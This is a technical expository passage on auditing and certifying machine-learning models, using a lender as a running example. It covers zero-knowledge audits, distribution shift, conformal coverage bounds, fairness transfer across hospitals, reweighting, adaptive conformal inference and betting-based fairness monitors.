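Instead of relying on a formula, the lender could prove in zero knowledge how its committed model performs on a set of audit cases. But Luck and colleagues showed that if the provider knew the audit cases beforehand, a valid proof about them may not carry over to new cases from the same population. One model had a certified accuracy of over 99% but an accuracy below 30% on new cases. They found that six of nine earlier certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable to this problem.

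Their remedy is to do things in a fixed order:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor then draws independent cases from the population and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the required standard on those cases.

The provider commits to a model before seeing the cases, so the model cannot depend on them. The usual bounds for a fresh test set require the same independence, so they apply even if the provider is dishonest.

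Suppose the regulator wants an error rate of at most t and allows a margin m. The model passes if its error rate on the n audit cases is at most t + m. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model whose true error rate is t or less fails with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nm²). The same bound applies to the probability that a model whose true rate is above t + 2m passes. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, the bound is below 0.1%. If t is 3%, the pass mark is 5%, and a pass shows that the true error rate is at most 7%. The exact binomial bound would lower that to about 5.7%.

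Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors need a continuing supply of fresh data, because each audit reveals its cases to the provider. If the weights are public, the provider does not need zero-knowledge proofs, but the audit cases must still be new.

The lender's two-year wait for outcomes has one advantage here. If the lender commits to its model on 1 March and the regulator picks the applicants afterwards, nobody could have fitted the model to the outcomes, because they do not exist yet. The regulator would still need to make sure the lender reports the defaults honestly.

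### Getting help from someone untrustworthy

A company might also offer a proof that it trained a model exactly as promised. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, point out that such a proof would not show that the model is good. The company may have used skewed data, and correct training sometimes produces a poor model. They asked how much data a client needs to check the model's quality with help from a company it does not trust.

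A fresh test set is enough to check that the error rate is below a fixed limit. Checking that the company has delivered a model close to the best available is harder, because an error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models of the same kind can achieve. Goldwasser and colleagues define a task called PAC verification, in which the client must either end up with a model nearly as good as the best in a stated family or reject the company's offer. The client must succeed with high probability even if the company cheats.

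The company can sometimes prove that no model in the family is much better than its own. Suppose the family consists of rules that approve everyone above some income. The company claims that 3% of applicants earn less than $20,000 and would repay, while another 3% earn more than $30,000 and would default. A rule that approves anyone in the low-income group also approves everyone in the high-income group, all of whom would default. A rule that approves no one in the low-income group rejects 3% of applicants who would repay. Either way, the error rate is at least 3%. The client only needs enough cases to check the two percentages.

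For a similar family of rules with d cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the client needs about √d cases to check a rule, while learning one from scratch takes about d. With 10,000 cut-offs, checking takes roughly 100 cases and learning takes 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The client is guaranteed an error rate at most slightly more than twice the best possible. The method uses identity testing, which checks whether samples come from a stated distribution, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that identity testing and checking a learned rule are closely related in general. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a family for which checking takes nearly as much data as learning, so a client cannot assume that checking will take much less data.

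In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) consider a client who wants to know which of two secret models is better. The client has two competing helpers, one of whom is assumed to be honest. In the simplest version, the client picks the test cases and asks both helpers for the correct answers and the models' outputs. If the helpers' reports differ, the client checks one disputed value itself to find out who was wrong, then uses the other helper's report. The client therefore makes one check instead of thousands. This could work well when someone can pay to find the correct answer, for example with a laboratory test. It would not help with loans, because neither helper could know whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

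## What a change in the data does to a guarantee

The fourth premise was that the assumptions of the proof hold in use. For the lender, the assumption most likely to fail is that next year's applicants come from the population it sampled. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a guarantee covers and the data the system receives in use. It can make a guarantee false even if nobody changes the model, the software or the cut-off.

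### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by what changes and what stays the same. For the lender, the features are the contents of an application, such as income and debts, and the outcome is whether the borrower repays.

- Covariate shift: the mix of features changes, but people with the same features repay as often as before. For example, the lender opens a branch near a university and gets more applicants under 25.
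- Label shift: the share of each outcome changes, but the people with each outcome look the same as before. For example, defaults rise from 4% to 8% in a recession, while defaulters have the same range of incomes and debts as earlier defaulters did.
- Concept shift: the relation between features and outcomes changes. For example, interest rates rise, and people with a certain income and debt default more often than people with the same figures did a year earlier.

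Label shift also changes the risk of individual applications. Suppose one kind of application is three times as common among people who will default as among people who will repay. If the default rate among all applicants rises from 4% to 8%, the rate for this kind of application rises from 11% to 21%, but a model fitted before the recession still predicts 11%.

Several kinds of shift often happen together. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) trace this to hidden causes that affect both the features and the outcome. If a town's largest employer closes, for example, incomes fall, and people whose incomes have not yet fallen also become more likely to default because their jobs are less secure. In a simulation from the paper, the outcome rose with a feature in every environment, but a hidden cause differed between environments, so a model fitted to all of them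 together learned that the outcome fell as the feature rose.

### How an average erodes

Suppose a lender predicts how much of each loan a borrower will repay and gives a conformal interval with 90% coverage. The interval contains the true amount for 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, who make up a ninth of all applicants. The average is 8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 50% = 90%. If the self-employed grow to 40% of applicants, average coverage falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%. The 90% guarantee was correct when the lender established it, and coverage within each group has not changed. Average coverage fell because the self-employed now make up a larger share of applicants.

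A change in the data can shift an average error rate most when the mistakes are concentrated in one group. Of the two lenders with a 2% error rate, one made its mistakes at random and the other always refused the same 200 creditworthy cash earners. Suppose 1,000 more creditworthy cash earners apply to each lender. The first lender's error rate stays at about 2%. The second lender refuses all the new applicants, so its error rate rises to 1,200 in 11,000, or about 11%.

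A shift can also raise coverage, for example if the self-employed become a smaller share of applicants. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that without further assumptions nobody can know in advance whether coverage will rise or fall. The old intervals will be too narrow if repayments become harder to predict, and wider than necessary if they become easier to predict.

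### How far coverage can fall

The total-variation distance between two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Coverage is the probability that a new case's prediction set contains the true answer, so it can change by at most this distance. If coverage is 90% before a shift of 0.2, it is at least 70% afterward. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives this bound in a few lines. The same reasoning applies to error rates, so after a shift of 0.2 the lender's 5% limit becomes 25%.

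The bound allows for the worst case. When the self-employed grow from a ninth of applicants to 40% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.29, so the bound allows coverage to fall by 29 points, to 61%. But coverage falls only to 77%, because the drop is the distance multiplied by the 45-point difference in coverage between the groups. It would fall the full 29 points only if the intervals were always right for salaried applicants and always wrong for the self-employed.

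Total variation can sometimes be replaced by a smaller distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new scores. This is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of old and new scores that fall below the cut-off. It is sufficient because coverage depends only on how many true answers score within the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to prove bounds that are generally tighter.

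However, using these bounds requires knowing the distance. Correia and Louizos consider it impractical to estimate total variation from samples alone. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is easy to estimate, but only from scores, and computing a new case's score requires its true answer. A lender that has the true answers for a sample of new applicants can measure coverage directly and does not need the bound. These bounds are therefore most useful to an owner who has another reason to believe the shift is small. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* similarly calls its own bound meaningless when the limit on the loss of coverage is very large.

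Correia and Louizos also derive a bound that needs no new outcomes. A classifier scores every possible answer, so the true answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. They use this range to bound the loss of coverage, averaged over all possible coverage targets, but warn that the bound may be loose. For example, the lender has only two possible answers, so without outcomes it can be sure that a set contains the true answer only if the set contains both. If 10% of its sets do, it can be sure of only 10% coverage.

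### A bound with an unobservable term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known bound on the error rate after a shift. For any model in a chosen family,

error on new population ≤ error on old population + D + λ

D measures the differences between the two populations that this family of models can detect. Any two models in the family disagree about some fraction of old applicants and some fraction of new ones. D is the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. λ (lambda) is the lowest total that any model in the family achieves when its error rates on the two populations are added together.

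The proof compares the lender's model with this best joint model:

1. On new applicants, the lender's model is wrong at most as often as the joint model is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree about new applicants at most D more often than about old ones.
3. They can disagree about an old applicant only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates.

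The new error rate of the lender's model is at most its old error rate plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of the joint model's two error rates. If the old error rate is 3%, D is 4 points and λ is 5%, the new error rate is at most 12%.

The lender can estimate D from applications alone, but it needs many of them. For rules that add up ten weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, the theorem's allowance for sampling error at a failure probability of 5% is about 60 percentage points with 10,000 applications from each population, and about 7 points with a million.

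A lender cannot estimate λ from applications alone, however many it has, because λ includes an error rate on the new population, and measuring that rate requires outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable" and finds that bounds of this type inevitably contain such a term. λ matters most for concept shift, because if the applications look the same as before and only the outcomes change, D is zero and the bound depends entirely on λ. A lender that assumes λ is small is assuming that some model in its family works well on both populations, which may no longer be true.

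### Why applications without outcomes are not enough

Suppose 4% of the lender's past applicants defaulted. In one possible future, 4% of new applicants default. In another, interest rates rise and 30% default. The applications are identical in both futures, so any program that examines only the applications must give the same result in both. The lender waits two years for final outcomes, so its guarantee could be false for much of that time before the lender had proof, although missed payments would give an earlier warning.

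*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a guarantee can fail on new data even when the relation between features and outcomes has not changed. Its example can be adapted to lending. Suppose every past applicant had an odd-numbered income in dollars and defaulted, while every new applicant has an even-numbered income and will repay. The outcome for any given income is the same as before, so this is a covariate shift. Any range of incomes contains almost the same share of both populations, so D is tiny for rules with an income cut-off. But the rule that fits the past perfectly is to refuse everyone, and it is wrong about every new applicant.

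The paper proves that no method can guarantee success from old outcomes and new applications if it assumes only covariate shift and a small D. Replacing the small D with the assumption that one model works well on both populations doesn't help. A lender could reasonably assume that people with nearly equal incomes have similar risks, which rules out the odd-and-even example. Its guarantee would then depend on that assumption, which new applications alone cannot confirm.

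Concept shift is probably the most common problem for tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the lender's). *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts such data with images. People label a photograph of a dog the same way everywhere, so shifts in image data mostly change which pictures appear. Tables, however, usually lack some variables that influence the outcome. For example, the lender's files don't record whether an applicant has relatives who could help with a payment. If such help becomes rarer, people with identical files will default more often.

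Reddy and colleagues also found evidence that hidden causes are widespread in standard tabular data sets. Neither paper establishes how often the relation changes in lending. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) observed that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in tabular data, even though credit scoring and medical diagnosis rely on such data.

### Coverage during COVID-19

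In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested conformal prediction on supply-chain records from before and during the pandemic. Each of the eight tasks was to predict one property of an order, such as its payment terms. For each task, Lee trained 50 models on records from before February 2020. Lee used the first half of the records from February to July to calibrate for 90% coverage, then measured coverage on the second half and on records from after July.

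| Property to predict | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms (whole order) | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms (single item) | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
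| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |

Every task had at least 35,000 calibration records, so an unlucky calibration sample cannot explain the falls. In the worst cases, the prediction sets also shrank, so a user would have seen more confident answers as they became less reliable.

The calibration data come from the start of the pandemic, so the table compares the pandemic's first months with the period that followed, not normal times with a crisis. The data may already have been changing in those first months. Coverage for the sales group was only 83.6% even before the later shift. Lee attributes this low coverage to the 459 possible answers, but the conformal guarantee holds for any number of answers, so a change in the data between the two halves of the calibration period seems a more likely cause.

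Poor design probably made some of the falls worse. For shipping condition and sales group, the models relied most on the sales document number, which a careful developer would have left out because later records contain almost none of the same numbers. The passage of time alone does not explain the results, because the falls were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the procedure on records from 2018 and 2019.

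Three standard shift detectors found a shift in all eight tasks, including the one where coverage fell by 0.1 points. This is unsurprising for the population stability index, a detector that is standard in credit scoring, because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift and the usual cut-off is 0.1. It is more informative that the detectors didn't predict which tasks would fail. The rank correlation between the shift they measured and the fall in coverage was at most 0.19, although eight tasks are too few to measure it precisely. The detectors measure how much the data changed, not whether the model relied on the part that changed, which is what affects coverage.

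Lee proposes measuring that reliance before release by calculating the share of a model's total feature importance that comes from its most important feature. In the eight tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the fall in coverage. Adding eight data sets from other fields gave 0.85, but four of those had no real shift, so their coverage was unlikely to fall whatever the model relied on. The measure failed for sales office, where one feature had 43% of the importance and coverage hardly changed. It also worked much less well for other types of model. It could help an owner decide which models to watch most closely, but it can't replace checking coverage on new outcomes.

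### Kidney disease in a second population

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports on five models trained to detect chronic kidney disease using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. Data from 60 patients were used to calibrate the models' prediction sets to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. Coverage, the share of sets that did contain it, was 80% to 98% on 61 other patients from the same hospital, but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. For three of the five models, more than 90% of the Boston sets still contained exactly one answer, so a doctor would have seen a definite diagnosis that was usually wrong.

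In Vellore, 62.5% of the patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. If the two sites had differed only in how common the disease was, the total-variation distance between them would have been 0.388, and coverage could have fallen by at most 39 points. It fell by 57 to 76 points, so the difference in disease rates (label shift) cannot be the whole explanation.

The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 features, and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from Vellore. The other features may also have been converted incorrectly. To decide which Boston patients had kidney disease, Eniolade used a formula based largely on creatinine, a substance in the blood that was also one of the models' inputs. A model that used creatinine sensibly should have done well, yet all five ranked patients little better than chance.

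Eniolade calls the comparison a stress test, not a formal validation, and it doesn't show how much coverage a typical hospital would lose. The kidney study does show that a procedure that is valid at one hospital provides no protection when somebody uses the model on incompatible records elsewhere. In radiology, the losses at new sites seem smaller. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that specificity (the share of people without a disease whom a model correctly clears) fell by up to 24%, while sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) mostly stayed above 85%.

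### Whether fairness transfers between hospitals

A model that is fair in one setting can be unfair in another. For *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions from about 12,000 cases in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the true condition was among the model's first three choices. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

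Each fairness measure requires different parts of the data to stay the same. Demographic parity carries over if the model's inputs have the same distribution within each group as before, even if people's outcomes change. Equalised odds carries over if the inputs have the same distribution as before among people in the same group with the same outcome. The Colombian data met neither requirement. The patients were older, some medical conditions were more common and others less, and the images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex.

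Correcting unfairness in one setting can increase it in another. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a model to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They used 17,641 patients from general units of a Boston hospital for training and tested the model on 10,442 patients from the same hospital's cardiac units. At first, the largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. After they adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds by age in the general units, the gap fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

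Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied the question on a larger scale, using 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital. They compared each model's fairness on other X-rays from that hospital and on a combination of five outside collections. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnostic task and patient characteristic, the correlation between the two was negative, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three others it was positive but weak. Fairness transferred in some cases, with a correlation of 0.98 for one condition across age groups. Overall diagnostic performance transferred well in every combination, so a hospital that checks only overall performance could easily miss a loss of fairness.

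In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford classified sick women and sick men as healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

Yang and colleagues also tested ways of choosing a model when data from the new hospital are unavailable. On average, models whose internal representations revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than models chosen for having the smallest gap at the original hospital. This statistical evidence is useful, but it does not guarantee a small gap at any particular hospital.

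Both teams' results also apply to proven fairness guarantees, although neither team started from one, because a Seldonian test on the original hospital's patients would have covered only that population.

### Guarantees that survive a shift

Some guarantees hold no matter how common each kind of case becomes, while others hold only under certain shifts. The table applies when only one kind of shift occurs and, for the two group fairness measures, when that shift takes the same form within each group.

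| Guarantee | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the error rate | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Marginal coverage | May fail | May fail | May fail |
| Separate coverage for each true answer | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| Equalised odds | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| Demographic parity | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Individual fairness, proved for all inputs | Holds | Holds | Holds |
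| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Local robustness | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The first two rows include the guarantees that people most often want, and any kind of shift can break them. Demographic parity still holds under concept shift because it compares approval rates, which don't depend on who repays. If higher interest rates make one group default more often, the lender's approval rates stay equal until it changes its model or cut-off, even if its approvals no longer make sense.

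The guarantees in the last three rows describe the model as a function, so they hold for any population. A monotone model never lowers a score because income rises, even in a recession. A robustness certificate from randomised smoothing has a failure probability, but it also belongs in this group because that probability comes from the noise the method adds, not from the choice of cases.

These guarantees do not depend on outcomes, so they stay valid when outcomes change but cannot show whether an answer is still right. Suppose a verifier has proved that the lender's model approves an applicant even if every amount in the application is wrong by up to 1%. If interest rates then rise and applicants with nearly the same figures usually default, the proof is still valid, but the model wrongly approves all of them.

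A shift can also change how many cases a certificate covers. The 34% limit for the certifiable image classifier described a share of new images from one population, so it may not hold for images from another camera, even though each existing proof about a single image still does. The rule for the aircraft networks covers every encounter with another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet away that meets its other conditions. If traffic patterns change so that dangerous encounters more often begin at 2,000 feet, the proof remains correct but applies to a smaller share of them.

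## Guarantees designed for changing data

A lender that expects its applicants to change can look for a guarantee that allows for some change. It replaces the assumption that new applicants resemble old ones with a different assumption, and it has a drawback, such as wider intervals, fewer decisions or weaker assurance.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If the lender knows how its mix of applicants has changed, it can weight each calibration case by how common its features are in the new population, divided by how common they were in the old one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that this weighting restores average coverage.

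Recall the lender whose 90% repayment intervals were right for 95% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones. Its coverage fell to 77% when the self-employed grew from a ninth of applicants to 40%. Suppose it has 900 calibration cases, 800 of them salaried:

1. Each self-employed case gets a weight of 0.4 ÷ 1/9 = 3.6, and each salaried case gets 0.6 ÷ 8/9 = 0.675. The weights add up to 900.
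2. The old threshold covers 760 salaried and 50 self-employed cases. That is 90% of the cases but only 693 of the weight, or 77%.
3. The lender raises the threshold until the covered cases have 90% of the weight. The total includes the new applicant's own weight, which the method treats as an infinitely high score. For a self-employed applicant, the lender needs 90% of 903.6, or about 813. A threshold that covers 792 salaried and 78 self-employed cases is enough, with a weight of 815.

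Coverage in the new population is then about 90% again, but it is still an average. In this example, the self-employed get only 78%.

All the intervals become wider, and the threshold becomes less certain because a few heavily weighted cases largely determine it. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the 900 cases are equivalent to about 490 equally weighted ones. If the new applicant's own weight is more than a tenth of the total, no finite threshold is high enough, and the interval includes every possible amount.

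The method assumes that people with the same features repay as often as before, that every kind of new applicant also appeared in the old population, and that the lender knows the weights. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* stresses that the weights must be exact or very close. The lender can estimate them by training a classifier to tell new applications from old ones. If the classifier gives an application an 80% chance of being new, that application's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

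Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, averaging over 5,000 random splits. After a simulated shift, coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with exact weights and 91.0% with estimated weights. These are good results, but the data had only five features, and the researchers created the shift by resampling, so the relation between features and outcomes could not change.

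Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for label shift, which weights cases by outcome. To use it, a lender needs the new default rate, which it can sometimes work out before anyone defaults. Suppose its model flags 80% of people who will default and 5% of people who will repay. At a default rate of 4%, it flags 8% of applicants. If it starts flagging 11%, the default rate must have risen to 8%, provided that people who will default and people who will repay each look the same as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates each group's new rate in ways like this and then resets the cut-offs to restore demographic parity. They have to change because, except in degenerate cases, no useful model satisfies demographic parity at two different sets of outcome rates.

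### Reweighting when the mix or the outcomes change

Priye and colleagues, who calculated how many cases a certificate for each group needs, also tested what happens to a certificate after the data shift. Their models sorted requests to a digital assistant by what the user wanted and answered only when confident enough. The aim was 90% precision, with at least 90% of the answered requests being right. Some requests were out of scope because they matched none of the available categories.

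Out-of-scope requests made up about 6% of the original data. When the researchers raised that share to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target. The researchers knew the exact weights because they had set the mix. The owner of a real system would usually have to estimate them, so 86.7% is the more realistic result.

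Another test left the requests unchanged and turned a share of the confident, correct answers into errors. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the old and new requests look identical and every weight is 1. When the share was 5%, recalibrating on new labelled requests achieved 91.3% precision while answering 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the procedure never issued a certificate, which is the right result for a safety test but leaves the owner without a usable system.

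Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that reweighting is also generally insufficient when the appearance of each class changes. On heavily distorted images of handwritten digits, ordinary conformal sets with an 80% coverage target had 37% coverage. They prove a lower limit on coverage for a method that uses the model's own predictions as labels, but the limit depends on a maximum distortion size that the user has to supply.

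### Covering every population within a set distance

A lender that can't predict how its applicants will change could ask for a guarantee that covers every population within a certain distance of the current one. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, do this for group fairness. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move the cases of one population, on average, to turn it into the other. Their audit calculates the largest fairness gap in any population within a distance δ. (Here δ is a distance, not a failure probability.)

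In the simplest version, no applicant's features may move by more than δ. Only applicants that close to the boundary between approval and refusal can then get a different decision, which gives the limit

worst-case gap ≤ current gap + m / s

where m is the share of applicants within δ of the boundary and s is the smaller group's share of all applicants. If the current gap in approval rates is 2 points, m is 1% and the groups are equally large, the worst case is at most 4 points. If the smaller group makes up only 10% of applicants, the limit rises to 12 points, because the same number of changed decisions affects a larger share of that group.

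The audit assumes that the proportions of groups and outcomes stay fixed. It therefore doesn't cover a recession that doubles the default rate or an increase in applications from one group, however large δ is.

The theory also doesn't determine δ. In an experiment on home equity credit applications, Ehyaei and colleagues set it to 0.01 and trained 10,000 models on samples of 1,000 cases. The worst-case figure usually exceeded the gap on the full data set. But the samples came from that data set, so the experiment tested protection against sampling error and gave no evidence that 0.01 is large enough for a real change in the population.

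A lender that chooses its own distance δ can pass by choosing a small one. A regulator could instead require δ to be at least as large as the biggest year-to-year change in the lender's records. This would base δ on some evidence, although a future change could be larger.

Stephen Giguere and colleagues (2022) use an assumption that outsiders can check more easily. Their method, Shifty, extends Seldonian algorithms to cases where the proportions of demographic groups change but the people within each group stay statistically the same. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the owner supplies the new proportions, exactly or as ranges, and the final test limits the model's unfairness in the new population instead of the old one.

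For example, a model might wrongly refuse 2% of good borrowers who earn a salary and 10% of those paid in cash, for both men and women. If a tenth of each sex are paid in cash, the overall rate is 2.8% for both. If the share paid in cash could rise to 30% among women, their rate could reach 4.4%. The gap would then be 1.6 points, which is within a 2-point limit, ignoring sampling error. If the share could reach 50%, the gap could be 3.2 points, so the algorithm should return no model. Employment statistics could help a regulator judge which range is reasonable.

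*Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared Shifty with its own method of retraining on adjusted data. Shifty made an existing method's models fairer, but retraining did better. The comparison gave Shifty the exact new distribution, so it does not show what happens when the owner's ranges are wrong.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds however much the mix of groups changes. If a model approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall approval rate can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix. The width of that range is the demographic parity gap, so if the gap is 3 points, the overall rate can vary by at most 3 points. This guarantee is easy to obtain, but it assumes that nothing changes within the groups, and it covers only the overall rate. Taturyan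 and colleagues consider changes in the mix of groups the main cause of bias after release, whereas the Wasserstein audit holds that mix fixed. An owner would need to know which kind of change to expect before choosing between the two methods.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of predicting the change, a system can adjust its intervals as outcomes arrive. In adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the system updates one number after each case:

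αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the permitted share of misses, αₜ is the miss rate the system aims for at case t, and errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how much αₜ changes after each case. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next interval. A hit raises αₜ by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

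The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval includes every possible answer, so the next case cannot be a miss and αₜ rises. It therefore never falls below −0.005. After T cases, αₜ has changed by γ times the difference between 0.1 × T and the number of misses. If it started at 0.1, it can have fallen by at most 0.105, so the number of misses exceeds a tenth of the cases by at most 0.105 / 0.005 = 21. For example, 10,000 cases can include at most 1,021 misses.

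This holds for any sequence of cases, even one designed to defeat the system. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over two-year windows stayed near 90% for all of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when intervals without the adjustment failed badly.

The guarantee applies only to average coverage over a long period. As with marginal coverage, a rule that ignores the data can satisfy it. For a 90% target, the rule can repeatedly give nine intervals that include everything and then an empty one. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a rule of this kind to show how little the guarantee requires, and *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes one as a baseline, calling its sets "practically useless". Adaptive conformal inference normally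 does much better, but the long-run guarantee doesn't prove that it will. Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but according to a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), none of the result's three main assumptions is reasonable to expect in practice.

Wide intervals in good years can therefore make up for misses in a recession, which doesn't help the people whose intervals missed.

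*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that strict control of the average can make the system less steady even when nothing has changed. If every interval had exactly a 90% chance of being right, 10,000 cases would produce about 1,000 misses, with a standard deviation of 30. Adaptive conformal inference allows only 21 excess misses, so it has to respond to bad luck as if the data had changed. The paper also proves that a method can avoid this added instability, up to a constant factor, if its limit on the average error shrinks no faster than 1/√T. The proposed method uses ordinary conformal sets and overrides them only when the limit requires it. This looser limit seems better for most owners.

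A stricter guarantee would be that the share of misses so far never exceeds one in ten. This allows no misses in the first nine cases, so the early sets have to be very large. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies how much larger this guarantee makes the sets.

### Monitoring by betting

A lender might prefer to keep its model and watch for signs that the guarantee has failed. Ordinary statistical tests are unsuitable for this because repeating them makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests a fair model every month on new data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

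Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets that the model treats two groups differently:

1. Before seeing the next decisions, the auditor chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1.
2. The auditor observes one decision from each group, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.
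3. The auditor's money is multiplied by 1 + λ × (decision in A − decision in B).
4. If the money reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the model is unfair.

With a stake of 0.45, the money grows by 45% if the model approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B. It shrinks by 45% in the opposite case and otherwise stays the same. If both groups have the same approval rate, gains and losses are equally likely, so no choice of stakes makes money on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and stop at any time.

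An auditor who knew the best stake would need about 63 pairs of decisions if approval rates were 80% and 60%, and about 840 pairs if they were 80% and 75%. Real auditors need more, because they have to learn a good stake from earlier results. Chugg and colleagues tested their method on data about credit defaults, insurance and the US census, and extended it to changing populations and to models that their owners retrain.

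The test doesn't assume that the population stays the same, but its guarantee covers only false alarms. If an auditor has not reached 20, the model may be fair or there may not be enough data yet. Small changes are especially hard to detect. Priye and colleagues used a different monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic and divided its permitted false-alarm rate among 40 scheduled checks. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a 2.5% change in outcomes only 11.3% of the time. A betting test might have done better, but the system would still have given many wrong answers before any alarm.

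### The wait for outcomes

Adaptive intervals and monitors of the error rate need outcomes, which the lender gets only after two years. Suppose its error rate rises from 3% to 5%. An auditor who bet on mistakes and knew the best stake would need about 520 outcomes to detect the rise. The lender approves 1,000 applicants a year at random, so the auditor would need about six months of applications and then have to wait two years for the last outcomes. By then the lender would have decided on about 25,000 applications.

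According to *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), late outcomes don't invalidate such a test if the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome. Loans don't meet this condition, because a borrower can default on a two-year loan after three months but can't finish repaying it until the end. If the lender counted outcomes as they arrived, the first results would be mostly defaults. It should either wait until every loan made in a given month has ended or monitor something with a fixed, shorter delay, such as missed payments in the first three months. With the second option, the guarantee would cover only early missed payments, not defaults.

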